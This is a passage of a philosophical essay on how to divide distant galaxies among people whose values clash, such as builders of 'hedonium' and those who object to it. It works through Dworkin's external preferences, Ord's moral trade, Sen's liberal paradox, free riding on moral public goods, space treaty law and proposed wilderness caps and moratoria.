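Dworkin's example of an impersonal preference is a man called Charles who hates the extinction of species. Charles opposes a useful dam because it would wipe out a small fish called the snail darter, but the community builds it anyway. He is so upset, and cares so little about anything else, that only a vast sum of public money, which he could spend on lobbying, would bring his satisfaction back to the general level. Dworkin doesn't think equality requires the payment, but he does think Charles must have an equal vote and an equal chance to argue his case. Dworkin adds that it is at least arguable that officials should weigh Charles's disappointment when they decide about the dam, perhaps according to its intensity. And if the community faces a long series of such decisions, it might have to defer to Charles at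 least once.

That leaves impersonal preferences with more influence than the 1977 argument did. Someone who loves wild galaxies is in much the same position as Charles. She would have no claim to extra stars as compensation, and would barely notice them anyway, but she might have some claim on the decision itself. If the community deferred to her once, it would keep one galaxy wild, and the builder would hardly notice. That would do little for her if she wants half of space kept wild.

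### Objections held as convictions

Many people who object to hedonium would say they are judging that it would be wrong to make it, rather than expressing a preference. We could find out what the gardener means by offering her a pill that would remove her horror. If the horror is only an aversion, like a dislike of the feel of velvet, she might gladly take the pill. If she refuses because the hedonium would still exist and she would only have stopped minding it, she has been making a claim about what is good.

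Such a claim seems out of place in a sum of satisfactions. Chang quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who thought it would be "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to include other people's judgments of social welfare in his own. If the gardener is right that hedonium is a desecration, that is a reason not to make it, even if nobody else agrees and she feels it only faintly. Ten billion people sharing her view wouldn't make it true if it were false. Dworkin similarly thinks that a caste system doesn't become more just when everyone accepts it, including the people at the bottom. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes a similar point about intensity in another essay in Nino's anthology. He thinks that when we decide what religious freedom people should have, it is irrelevant that the majority is very keen to spread its practices and the minority is lukewarm about religion.

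If the gardener argued her case on its merits, she would lose the advantage of numbers and strong feelings. But other people would have to consider whether she is right, which they needn't do if they simply add her distress to a total. The number of people who share her conviction could still matter as evidence. If nearly everyone who thinks carefully about hedonium is repelled by it, that is some reason to suspect that something is wrong with it. But a thousand people who picked up the view from one another provide little more evidence than one person does.

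Somebody also has to decide who has won the argument. If a vote decides it, the number of people who share the gardener's preference counts again. Hart would see nothing unequal in that, but Dworkin would ask whether a majority may remove the liberty at stake.

### Malice, sympathy and fish

Chang describes a narrower filter, proposed by the economist John Harsanyi, that would exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Harsanyi held that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. A spiteful person would still belong to the moral community, but his spiteful preferences would not count.

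Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences would rule out few objections to the use of distant space. It would exclude the preferences of anyone who merely envied the builder his billion galaxies, or who wanted digital minds to exist only so that he could enjoy tormenting them. But the gardener and the lover of wilderness wish nobody ill, and someone who would forbid digital minds for fear that their owners would abuse them is acting out of kindness. Harsanyi also built social utility from personal preferences alone, leaving out moral ones, so he would not have counted a purely moral objection, though he could still have counted one based on plain disgust.

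He at first counted altruistic preferences, such as a person's concern for family and friends, but by 1988 he had come to agree with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude every external preference, even kind ones. That seems a serious loss, since much of what people want for others is admirable. Dworkin's reason is that kindness is often selective. If many people feel especially sorry for orphans and officials count that sympathy, orphans will get more than equality would otherwise give them, and disabled people whom fewer people pity will get less. Chang agrees with the exclusion because counting people's love for particular others makes an impartial sum partial. A popular man's headache, for example, would matter more than a recluse's. Chang doesn't rely on the argument about logical space, since a father who loves his own children more than other people's isn't asserting a theory of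 justice.

If officials weigh digital minds' own interests directly, the minds lose nothing when the filter excludes human sympathy for them. If officials don't, that sympathy may be the minds' only protection.

Chang disagrees with Dworkin about personal preferences that grow out of external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to have less so that others can have more. In 1977 Dworkin called such a preference "parasitic" on external preferences and excluded it as well. Chang points out that if an environmentalist enjoys recycling because of her moral convictions, a planner who ignored that enjoyment would see her hours of sorting bottles as a waste and would have a reason to discourage them. The economist Michael Hanemann noted that when economists estimated the demand for fish before the Second Vatican Council, none of them proposed leaving out Catholics, who ate it from a sense of duty.

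Chang would therefore count people's moral views when they shape what people want for their own lives, and exclude them when they concern how others should live. If a woman doesn't want to come across pornography in the street, for moral reasons, the state has a legitimate reason to restrict its public display, but her disapproval of what her neighbours read at home is not a legitimate reason to restrict what they read there.

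Under this rule, the gardener could ask to live far enough from any hedonium that she never has to come across it. Her demand for a total ban would not count, but neither would a wish for one wild galaxy to exist somewhere. Because the rule depends only on what a preference is about, it excludes even some wishes that would take almost no resources to grant.

The gardener might object that knowing about the hedonium distresses her, and that her distress is as personal as a toothache. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined a "good", and that if getting one's way about other people's lives counts as one, every external preference becomes personal. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have had something narrower in mind, perhaps only the holder's own sensory or physical experiences. Williams suggested that a utilitarian might disregard any pain people feel only because of views that are irrational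 by utilitarian standards. Either restriction would keep her distress out of the count, even though she would still feel it. Whether hedonium could make her worse off if she never heard of it is a separate question about welfare.

### The builder's claim goes too

The builder's preference isn't personal either, although the filter has so far seemed to protect him. He won't live among the hedonium or feel any of its pleasure. He wants it to exist because he thinks the universe would be better for it, and he would refuse a pill that made him stop caring. His preference is political if hedonium consists of subjects who would receive the resources, and impersonal if it doesn't. Either way it is external, so a rule that excludes the gardener's objection for being external must also exclude the builder's ambition.

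Without that ambition, he has only the ordinary wants he shares with the gardener, and 25 stars will satisfy those. Officials who ignore external preferences can no longer cite how much he values the other galaxies as a reason to give them to him.

Harsanyi's filter can't keep the builder's preference and drop hers, because neither is malicious. It also doesn't help to say that he only wants to use his own resources, whereas she wants to interfere with somebody else's. Nobody owns the distant galaxies yet, and he can't appeal to ownership to settle whether he should become the owner. Liberals use this argument to defend a man who reads a book his neighbours disapprove of, and it works there because what he reads is his own affair. John Stuart Mill held that a person's independence is absolute in matters that merely concern himself, but what happens to a billion galaxies can hardly concern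 the builder alone.

People with selfish linear preferences would keep their claims. Suppose a collector wants galaxies simply to own them, his satisfaction equals the fraction of the billion galaxies that he owns, and each galaxy contains 250 billion stars, as the Milky Way does. An official wants to maximise the total satisfaction of the collector and ten billion gardeners, counting only personal preferences. She should give stars to the gardeners until each has about 1.6 billion, because up to that point an extra star adds more to a gardener's satisfaction than to the collector's. The gardeners would then have about 6% of all the stars and the collector would have the other 94%. Someone who wanted the same galaxies as homes for trillions of happy people would get no more than any gardener, because that wish is an external preference and would not be counted.

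Dworkin remarked in 1981 that it counts against a conception of equality if people get more for themselves the less they care about equality. A rule that favours the collector over the altruist invites a similar complaint. But the fault lies partly in adding up preferences, which Dworkin did not endorse. Hart notes that Dworkin said his arguments against an unrestricted utilitarianism were not arguments for a restricted one.

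### Dividing space without external preferences

The filter still lets officials count the gardener's ordinary wants, which are personal, and give everybody a generous share. But it removes the justification for the other half of the compromise, which gives nearly everything else to people with linear preferences, whenever those preferences are moral.

Dworkin's alternative was equality of resources, which means transferring resources until no further transfer would make people's shares more equal. If ten billion people divide the model's billion galaxies, each gets a tenth of a galaxy. The builder can turn his tenth into hedonium, but that is only a ten-billionth of what he hoped for. The gardener can keep her tenth free of it and has no say over his.

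People would still act on their convictions about the universe when they used their own shares. If a tenth of humanity wanted wilderness, a tenth of the galaxies could stay wild. If one person in a hundred wanted hedonium, it would fill ten million galaxies. That would be a disaster for someone who can't tolerate even one such galaxy, and under Dworkin's argument, her only remedy would be to persuade people to use their shares differently.

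Equal shares are not the only possibility. Scanlon would replace preferences with an objective judgment of how much various benefits and burdens matter. This supports giving everyone the means to live well but doesn't obviously settle who should have the billionth galaxy. People who may one day live in distant galaxies would have personal preferences about them, and those would clearly still count if external preferences were left out.

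Equal division also gives billions of people a tenth of a galaxy each when a few stars would be enough, while the builder, who has a use for everything being divided, gets almost none of it. Dworkin's argument restricts only what officials may count when they divide things up, so it doesn't forbid people to bargain over their shares afterwards, even for reasons the officials had to ignore. Amartya Sen showed that rights over one's own choices can lead to results everyone would prefer to avoid, and Chang's solution is to let people give up those rights by agreement. The gardener could offer the builder most of her tenth of a galaxy if he agrees to build something other than hedonium there.

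## The case for letting people trade over each other's plans

On the trading view, an objection to how somebody else uses a galaxy counts for as much as the objector would give up to prevent that use. Nobody has to decide whether the gardener's horror at hedonium is a taste, a conviction or a prejudice. If she wants less hedonium, she can offer its builders something in exchange, and if she would give up nothing, they may carry on. The same test applies to the builder. He lost his claim under Dworkin's filter because his ambition was as external as her objection, but under trading he may fill as many galaxies as other people will sell him.

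### Paying the builder to build something else

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the poor, but he eats meat and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and he will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more valuable. Ord calls a trade "pure" if both parties think the result is morally better, and "mixed" otherwise, as it would be if Victoria paid a stranger to give up meat.

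Even people with opposite views can trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since their donations would roughly cancel out, they send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like.

The gardener and the builder can trade in stars. Suppose each has the equal share of a tenth of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars, and the builder again thinks blissful musicians are 90% as valuable per star as hedonium. The gardener has no objection to musicians, so she offers him some of her stars if he makes musicians on all of his, including the ones she gives him. He would need 27.8 billion stars of musicians to match 25 billion stars of hedonium, so he is better off by his own values if she gives him more than 2.8 billion.

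Suppose she minds every galaxy of hedonium equally, so that his tenth of a galaxy lowers her satisfaction by only 10⁻¹¹. Giving up 2.8 billion of her 25 billion stars lowers it by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is 200 times less, so she gains from the trade. By Ord's definition this is a pure moral trade, since she thinks it leaves the world with less of something terrible and he thinks it leaves the world with more of something good.

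The price could be anywhere between 2.8 billion stars and nearly everything she owns. Ord leaves the exact figure to bargaining theory, but points out that each side compares an offer with the default, which is what would happen without a deal. Under the default here, the builder can build, so the gardener has to pay him. If he needed her consent, he would have to pay her.

Someone who can't tolerate even one galaxy of hedonium is in a weaker position. Buying out one builder does nothing for her if another goes ahead, and once all the others have signed, the last one can demand almost anything. Ord suggests that people who can't settle on a middle option might use a lottery. She would gain nothing from keeping hedonium out of half the galaxies, but she would gain something from a 50% chance of keeping it out of all of them. The builders would give up only 5% of what they hoped for, on average,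 because they would still have musicians if they lost the lottery.

These trades require trust. Ord distinguishes factual trust, that the other party is keeping to the deal, from counterfactual trust, that they would have acted differently without it. Among friends, an annual check may be enough for factual trust, but distance makes it much harder in space. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and calculates that one round of messages to and from the edge would take 110 million years. Inspectors could travel to a galaxy to check whether its inhabitants were honouring their agreements, but the inhabitants might destroy the inspectors. The easiest time to reach an agreement would be before the first probes leave. Even then, it would have to bind minds that go on learning and changing for billions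 of years, and the Center doubts that anyone can reliably preserve those minds' goals for so long.

People seldom make such trades even on Earth. Ord describes a website called Repledge, which planned to match Republican donors with Democratic ones before the 2012 US presidential election and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades, presumably for legal reasons. The Center suggests that opposed donors may each overrate their own side's effectiveness, and that some people give mainly to show which side they are on. Better advice might reduce this overconfidence, but it wouldn't help with donors who give to show their allegiance, because they don't want anyone to cancel their gift.

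### Two owners and one machine

Letting owners bargain also answers a well-known puzzle about liberty. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Sen (1970) thought society should leave private matters to you, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people are "nosey" enough to care. He then showed that even a very weak form of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that one outcome is better for society than another if everyone prefers it.

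Sen's example was a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man. It works equally well with galaxies. Suppose P and H own one galaxy each, and there is only one machine that can make hedonium. They rank the possible outcomes like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | No hedonium | Hedonium in P's galaxy | Hedonium in H's galaxy |
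| H | Hedonium in P's galaxy | Hedonium in H's galaxy | No hedonium |

P would keep her galaxy wild if she could, but if there must be hedonium, she wants it where she can make sure it doesn't spread. H values a galaxy of hedonium at 1, a galaxy of musicians at 0.9 and a wild galaxy at 0. He gets 1.9 if P's galaxy has hedonium and his has musicians, 1 if his has hedonium and hers is wild, and 0.9 if his has musicians and hers is wild.

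If each owner decides what happens in their own galaxy, P chooses no hedonium anywhere over hedonium in her galaxy, and H chooses hedonium in his galaxy over none. But both prefer hedonium in P's galaxy to hedonium in H's, so the Pareto principle favors the outcome P has already rejected. Whichever outcome we pick, another one beats it. Econlib describes the same cycle, using the book as the example.

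Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such circles if it accepts any set of rankings, follows unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle) and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. He concluded that the Pareto principle can't be a universal rule. Dworkin's filter would also break the circle, because if P and H thought only about their own galaxies, P would never prefer to have the hedonium in hers.

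The trading view lets P and H keep both their rights and their preferences about each other. If they don't cooperate, P refuses the machine and H uses it in his galaxy. Both would rather it were used in her galaxy, so they sign a contract in which she accepts the machine and he promises to make no hedonium himself. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) tells the story of the book this way, with the two men agreeing that the prude will read it. On this view, a right is a power that its owner may use, keep or sell, so nobody violates P's right to a galaxy without hedonium if she has sold it.

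Sen doubted that contracts solve the problem so easily. P still prefers no hedonium to hedonium in her own galaxy, so once she has the machine she has a reason to switch it off, and somebody must watch her. In the original story, somebody would have to check that the prude was reading and not just turning the pages. A state that enforced such contracts would be policing people's private lives, which seems at odds with defending liberty. Inspecting a galaxy would take much longer than inspecting a bedroom, but it seems less intrusive.

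Sen also questioned whether people would sign such contracts just because they prefer the result. P might wish that H made no hedonium and still think it wrong to buy control of what he does in his own galaxy. Sen wrote in a 1996 article in *Analyse & Kritik* that thinking about the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". In 1970 he suggested that the best protection for liberty may be people who respect each other's personal choices, whatever the rules for social decisions. A defender of trade can accept this, since people who feel that way needn't make offers.

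Two of Sen's critics, Hillinger and Lapham, saw no general presumption in favour of individual freedom when one person's choices affect the welfare of others. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that such a liberalism would protect an action only as long as nobody objected to it, and called it an "empty box". The trading view avoids this charge because the builder may go ahead even if everyone else alive objects, unless they offer him a price he accepts. But he must own the galaxy first, and a theory of trade doesn't determine who should own it.

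### When a million people want the same thing

Two people with linear aims usually can't gain much by trading with each other. If each owns one galaxy, even finding a use for both galaxies that each person likes as much as their own favourite would only double the value each gets. Forethought's February 2026 essay on moral public goods finds far larger gains when many people share a cause that none of them cares about very much.

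Suppose each of a million people owns a distant galaxy, and can fill it either with copies of himself or with something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. To each person, a galaxy of his own copies is worth 1, a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001, and a galaxy of someone else's copies is worth nothing. If they all act alone, everyone makes copies and gets 1. If they all make the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, because he values what is in all million galaxies instead of only his own.

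The problem is free riding. If one owner goes back to making copies while the other 999,999 keep their word, that owner gets 999.999 + 1, a little more than 1,000. Every owner has the same temptation, and if they all give in, each gets 1 again.

Forethought's example includes no one who hates the shared good, and adding such people can reverse the result. Suppose the shared good is hedonium, and 600,000 of the owners value each galaxy of it at 0.001, as before, while the other 400,000 disvalue it at 0.002. If the supporters coordinate and fill their own galaxies with hedonium, each of them gets 600 instead of 1, and each objector loses 1,200. Every galaxy of hedonium benefits the supporters by 600 in total and harms the objectors by 800, so the owners together lose 200 per galaxy, even before we count the copies its owner has given up.

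Although the objectors have more at stake, they can't buy the supporters out. A supporter who went back to making copies would lose 599. Even if the objectors handed over all 400,000 of their galaxies, each supporter would get only two thirds of a galaxy for making more copies.

They need a substitute. Suppose the supporters value a galaxy of musicians at 0.0009 and the objectors don't mind musicians. If the supporters switched to musicians, each would get 540 from their own galaxies, 60 less than before. The objectors could make up the difference by filling a sixth of their own galaxies, about 66,700, with musicians. Each objector would lose a sixth of her copies and avoid a harm of 1,200, which is a very good trade for her.

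But the absence of hedonium is itself a moral public good, so objectors can free-ride on one another's contributions. One objector can trade her sixth of a galaxy for a switch from hedonium to musicians in only one and a half galaxies. The switch spares her a loss of 0.003, but she gives up 0.167 to get it. She does better to keep her copies and hope that the other 399,999 objectors contribute.

Governments usually deal with free riding by taxing everyone. Forethought favours spreading power widely and having a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for, but admits that a minority may pay for things its members don't care about. A minority that objects to those things could fare much worse. In the example, the supporters of hedonium are a majority, and if they taxed everyone's galaxies to make it, each objector would lose 2,000 as well as her own copies. A tax on only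 the people who wanted hedonium would be fairer, but it would give them a reason to deny wanting it.

Voluntary contracts would leave the objectors' galaxies alone. Forethought was at first optimistic about them, because superintelligent AI could make it easier to negotiate and to make credible promises. It now thinks free riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good, and then truthfully say they had no reason to contribute.

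Forethought also considers cooperation without contracts. The universe may contain enormous numbers of agents who reason as we do but are too far away for us ever to affect. On one theory of rational choice, my decision to support a shared good is evidence that they will do the same, so I should count all their contributions when I choose. I can't free-ride on them, because keeping my galaxy for copies would be evidence that they are keeping theirs. Objectors who accepted the theory could reason the same way about refraining from hedonium. But the effect depends on people accepting the theory and on how closely other agents' decisions resemble ours.

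The case for trade rests on other assumptions too. Many people today seem to give a roughly fixed fraction of their income to good causes, and hardly change it when they learn that some charities achieve far more than others. If people in the future are like this, they won't devote more of their resources to a shared good even if the same resources produce a thousand times as much of it. There may also be fewer goods that people share. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, if only a narrow range of futures would be nearly ideal, trade between people who partly agree is the most likely way to reach one. But the paper warns that much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of these, hedonists and their critics may find less to agree on.

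People also may not coordinate on what the largest number of them want. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of benefit to his nation at 0.01 and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. Joining a billion other nationalists is worth 10 million to him, while joining all ten billion people is worth 1 million, so he joins the nationalists. By the same reasoning, people who want a human cosmos might do better by cooperating with each other than by joining a wider coalition that is also willing to create digital minds.

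The same mechanism would help people who want wilderness. Forethought sees no value in nature preserves, so it would prefer that these people not coordinate and instead use their galaxies for themselves, which it thinks has some small positive value. Preservationists would make the opposite judgment, and a system of trade can't determine who is right. If they give up copies of themselves to keep their galaxies wild, they get their preserve on the same terms as anyone who makes a sacrifice for hedonium.

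### Who can afford to object

The Center on Long-Term Risk says that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". How much people will pay depends on their wealth as well as on how much they care, so a rich person with a passing preference can outbid a poor person who cares far more.

Equal shares would largely answer this objection. Suppose one person in a hundred wants to make hedonium and everyone else minds it. Buying out all hundred million builders at 2.8 billion stars each would take about 0.11% of the others' stars, if the others could overcome free riding. People like the gardener would even have an advantage, because they would have so many stars they hardly need.

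The satiable-share compromise is much harder on them, because it gives the gardener only 25 stars, which is plenty to live on but almost nothing to bargain with. The least the builder would accept is one of her stars for switching about nine of his to musicians. If all ten billion people had 25 stars and traded every one at that rate, they could switch about nine galaxies out of a billion.

The majority would do better to bargain before the division, while the builders who want the distant galaxies still need its agreement. It could then accept the compromise on condition that the builders make musicians, or keep some galaxies wild. This works only if the builders need the majority's consent, since otherwise they could take the galaxies without agreeing to any conditions. Animals, and digital minds that don't exist yet, can't bargain, so trading protects them only as far as someone else will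 give something up for them.

Some people who had enough resources to trade would refuse. The Center notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. A woman who thinks hedonium is a desecration might be insulted by an offer of more stars for tolerating it, but might listen if its builders offered to spare a thousand living worlds.

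### Feigned objections and threats

Trade also rewards people for lying about what they want. When the gardener is paying, she has a reason to understate her horror so that the builder will accept less. If he needed her consent, or if a public fund compensated objectors, she would have a reason to exaggerate it. The builder may be tempted to lie too. He might plan all along to make musicians, and mention hedonium only because he has heard that she will pay him to give it up.

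Ord regards this second kind of trust, about what someone would have done otherwise, as a big obstacle to moral trade. A contract can require the builder to make musicians, but it can't establish what he would have made without it, and he may not know either. Even honest bargaining can fail when people keep their values private. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that a buyer and a seller will make every deal that would benefit both. If the builder demands 10 billion stars because he thinks the gardener is desperate, but she would give up at most 8 billion, he makes the hedonium even though both would have been happy with 5 billion.

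Some people may go further and take up a practice in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord imagines a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat for this reason. Ord compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless because someone else will cover their losses, and concedes that it could erode much of the value of moral trade in some areas. But he doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people who strongly believed that their offers to pay were doing harm would stop making them.

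This seems right about Victoria, who can spend her money on another cause. It is less reassuring when each objector decides separately. Each payment might encourage more people to announce plans for hedonium, but the objector who pays gets one builder to stop and bears only part of the harm from the new announcements. Objectors might have to act together to stop making offers, and they would face the same free-riding problem as in paying together.

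An outright threat is worse. Suppose a man cares only about copies of himself, and a million other owners would each give up at most 0.002 of a galaxy to prevent a galaxy of hedonium. He says he will make one unless they give him some of what they own. If they can't coordinate, he has little to gain, because no single owner would give him more than 0.002 of a galaxy, and carrying out the threat would use up a galaxy he could fill with copies. But if they can coordinate, together they would give up to 2,000 galaxies to stop him. The same ability to coordinate that made the owners a thousand times better off also gives him a reason to threaten them.

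Forethought acknowledges this danger. It doesn't expect threats to leave the threatened people worse off overall by their own standards, because they also gain so much from coordination. It is more worried about people who care mainly about preventing terrible things, since they are exposed to the threats but gain less from coordination.

The objectors could adopt a policy of never paying. If the blackmailer believed them, he would have nothing to gain from carrying out his threat, and he would give up a galaxy of copies by doing so. But the same policy would stop the objectors from making a good deal with the sincere builder. The builder and the blackmailer make the same demand and differ only in what they would do if no one could pay. A law might forbid people to make things merely to extract payment, but a court would then have to determine their motives. The alternative is to forbid the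 worst things outright, whatever the owner's motive, which would mean setting some limits that no one could buy or sell.

### Galaxies whose owners don't mind

Some external preferences could be satisfied without payment. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* imagines an agent that gains control of everything within reach and then must decide how much say to give everyone else. A clever despot would share with rivals who might have won in its place. The author calls such rivals "allies, not friends", because the despot shares with them only to insure itself against defeat. A cosmopolitan agent would also help those who never had a chance of winning, and would spend resources on things it dislikes because somebody else likes them.

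The author would let groups of people with similar wishes run their own regions, larger or smaller according to how much is at stake for them. If three people share a flat and two want red walls while the third wants blue, they should paint the third person's favourite part blue and the rest red, rather than paint everything purple. People may also have preferences about the whole universe, including places they will never see. The author would have these preferences "globally, weakly implemented". They could apply in somebody else's region if the people there are indifferent, but would give way if those people care about having the opposite.

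Suppose the collector owns a million galaxies and doesn't care what they contain. Under this rule, the gardener's wish for less hedonium would apply in the collector's galaxies, and he would lose nothing. The builder's own galaxies would be exempt. If the builder also wanted hedonium in the collector's galaxies, his wish would conflict with the gardener's there, and both might get something. Unlike a market, the rule would help objectors who own nothing, since they would get their way for free wherever nobody minded.

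How much this helps an objector depends on how her objection changes with the number of galaxies. If she minds each galaxy equally, she benefits from every indifferent owner. If she wants half of space kept wild, she may get it if enough owners don't care. If she can't bear even one galaxy of hedonium, the rule does nothing for her as long as one builder remains.

The rule would also need a threshold. Otherwise, an owner who liked hedonium very slightly more than musicians could be exempt, because he would not strictly be indifferent. Trade could deal with many such cases, because he would ask very little to change his plans. But the collector, who is indifferent, would then have a reason to claim he had grown fond of hedonium, since the gardener would have to pay him for what she had been getting free.

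## The case for letting the living set limits

The gardener could also ask for a law. Instead of her paying the builder to make musicians, everyone alive would vote on whether anyone may make hedonium, and nobody could buy an exemption. The law would apply to the blackmailer as well as the sincere builder, and it would help people who have nothing to trade. But it would also govern galaxies that no voter will ever own or visit, so its defenders have to explain where the voters' authority comes from.

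### Galaxies without owners

Their best answer is that the builder doesn't own these galaxies either. When neighbours forbid a man to paint his house purple, they restrict what he may do with something he already owns. But if people agree on a limit before anyone divides distant space, they take nothing from the builder, because the limit is one of the terms on which he gets his galaxies.

Existing law supports part of this. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" in Article I. Article II says space is "not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or by any other means. Article VI requires states to authorise and continually supervise private operators. So no government could make Andromeda its territory by getting there first, and some government would have to license the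 builder's probes and could attach conditions.

The treaty leaves a lot open. Article II prohibits national appropriation, so the builder could argue that a private person may still own a galaxy. Under Article VIII, people keep their title to the objects they launch, including any they construct on a celestial body. If he turned a planet into hedonium, he could claim it as an object he had constructed, though his opponents could call this appropriation by use. Article IX requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" and to consult before interfering with one another's activities, but these duties hardly limit him in a galaxy where nobody else is active. Article I also makes space free for all states to use, which supports the builder at least as much as the gardener. And any state can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

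"All mankind" presumably includes people who aren't born yet. Living people would then be trustees of distant space. They would have more authority to keep it intact than to use it up, but not much authority to run it according to their own tastes.

Trustees have a particular reason to be careful with decisions they can't reverse. People who leave a galaxy wild can still settle it later, but they can't make it wild again once it is settled. If hedonium contains subjects, dismantling it might kill them. Suppose a probe left at 99% of the speed of light and people on Earth regretted it a thousand years later. A radio message calling it back would take another 99,000 years to catch up, and whatever received the message might not obey. Waiting loses little by comparison, since only about three galaxies move out of reach each year. This is a good argument for delay but a weaker one for any particular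 ban, because a ban that nobody could ever repeal would also be irreversible.

The satiable-share compromise also raises a question of consent, because it is made in the name of everyone alive. If a government or a group of companies handed out the galaxies and called this humanity's decision, people could reasonably object that they had never agreed to it. If their agreement matters, they must be free to refuse or to set conditions. Whereas the trading view gives the majority conditions only if the builders need its cooperation, a requirement of consent means the builders owe a say even to people too weak to get in their way. Dworkin likewise thought that Charles, who hated the extinction of the snail darter, deserved an equal vote and a hearing.

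The builder is also entitled to a vote. The need for consent doesn't determine how many people must agree or what they may forbid.

### Using one-eighth

Some limits cap how much people may use, whatever they use it for. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) proposed that humanity should never use more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential, leaving the rest wild. They chose one-eighth because three more doublings in use would exhaust the whole supply.

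They take iron as their guide, since world production has doubled about every 20 years since the early Industrial Revolution, or 3.5% a year. If the space economy grew at that rate, it would reach the one-eighth mark in about 400 years. It would reach a quarter 20 years later, half after 40 years and everything after 60. People would have those 60 years to turn a growing economy into one that needs no new materials. At 10% a year, roughly China's rate over three decades, they would have only 22 years. Even a large new source of material would add surprisingly little time. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much as the main asteroid belt, but that would add only about 60 years at 3.5% growth.

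For now, the cap would hardly restrict anyone. One-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves, and Elvis and Milligan estimate that it could make two million rings of girders around Earth's orbit. They want the rule adopted early because adopting it will be much harder once some people depend on exceeding the cap.

If people applied the same fraction to the rest of the cosmos, they could use 125 million of the billion galaxies in the model and would leave the rest alone. With Ord's 20 billion, they could use 2.5 billion. The builder would lose 87.5% of what he hoped for, far more than he would lose to someone who wants half of space kept wild. The gardener's satisfaction would fall only from 0.9996 to 0.9968, even if the rule cut her share of the Milky Way from 25 stars to about three.

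The case for the cap is also much weaker on this scale. Elvis and Milligan treat the Solar System as closed, and they worry about running out faster than people can react. At 3.5% growth, an economy that had used up one solar system would need 250 billion of them after 38 doublings, or about 760 years. But the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach most of its stars in that time. Travel time would end exponential growth long before the galaxies ran out. If settlers spread at a steady speed, the volume they have reached grows as the cube of the time, so they would take as long to go from one-eighth of the reachable universe to all of it as they took to reach the first eighth. Even at nearly the speed of light, they would then have more than eight billion years to stop, and the expansion of space would give them longer.

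Anyone who wants seven-eighths of the galaxies left alone therefore has to argue that wilderness is worth keeping for its own sake. Elvis and Milligan deliberately avoid that argument. They define wilderness as a place that people may visit and study but not use as a resource, and they want it mainly for the sake of future humans. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston went further in the 1980s, arguing that people should respect any natural place striking enough to deserve a proper name, whether or not anything lives there. His principle works well for Olympus Mons but is harder to apply to billions of galaxies that nobody has looked at closely, although his followers could reply that each of them would deserve a name if somebody did.

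Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed protecting smaller areas, as parks on Mars. Under their rules, as listed by Elvis and Milligan, visitors would leave no waste or spacecraft parts, keep to set routes and landing areas, and sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles. A park system protects special places, so a cosmic version might need to cover only a few galaxies. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews more demanding proposals, in which people have obligations to planets and moons themselves. Their supporters cite the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that such protection is feasible. But governments can send rangers or inspectors to American wilderness areas and Antarctica, while nobody could patrol a reserve a billion light years away.

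How much the builder loses under a cap also depends on what the cap counts. Elvis and Milligan suggest surface area for planets and mass for most asteroids, and they would let people offset heavy use in one place with lighter use in another. Galaxies differ enormously in size. If the cap counted galaxies and the builder could choose the largest eighth, he might get most of the stars. If that eighth held two-thirds of them, he would lose a third of the stars instead of 87.5%, and someone who cared only about the number of untouched galaxies would lose nothing.

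### Forbidding new minds

Other limits let people use every galaxy but forbid one particular activity there. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to produce, or knowingly risks producing, conscious experience in machines, which he calls synthetic phenomenology.

Metzinger argues that we should never risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might add to it dramatically and irrevocably, because they could far outnumber humans. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or an account of suffering that would apply to all hardware, so nobody can yet calculate the risk. He thinks it is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size. He also points out that if a system learns faster because it can't escape its pain, companies will have a financial reason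 to build it that way.

Metzinger's ban covers creating such minds, so if the builder's hedonium ran on machines, the ban would stop him for as long as it lasted. But Metzinger gives most weight to preventing suffering, and he lists four conditions that he considers necessary for suffering, so blocking any one of them would prevent it. Two of these are consciousness and a conscious model of oneself, which lets a system experience the suffering as its own. If the builder could show that his hedonium felt pleasure but had no model of itself, Metzinger's main reason for banning it would no longer apply. The gardener might dislike this kind of hedonium even more, since its simplicity is part of what repels her.

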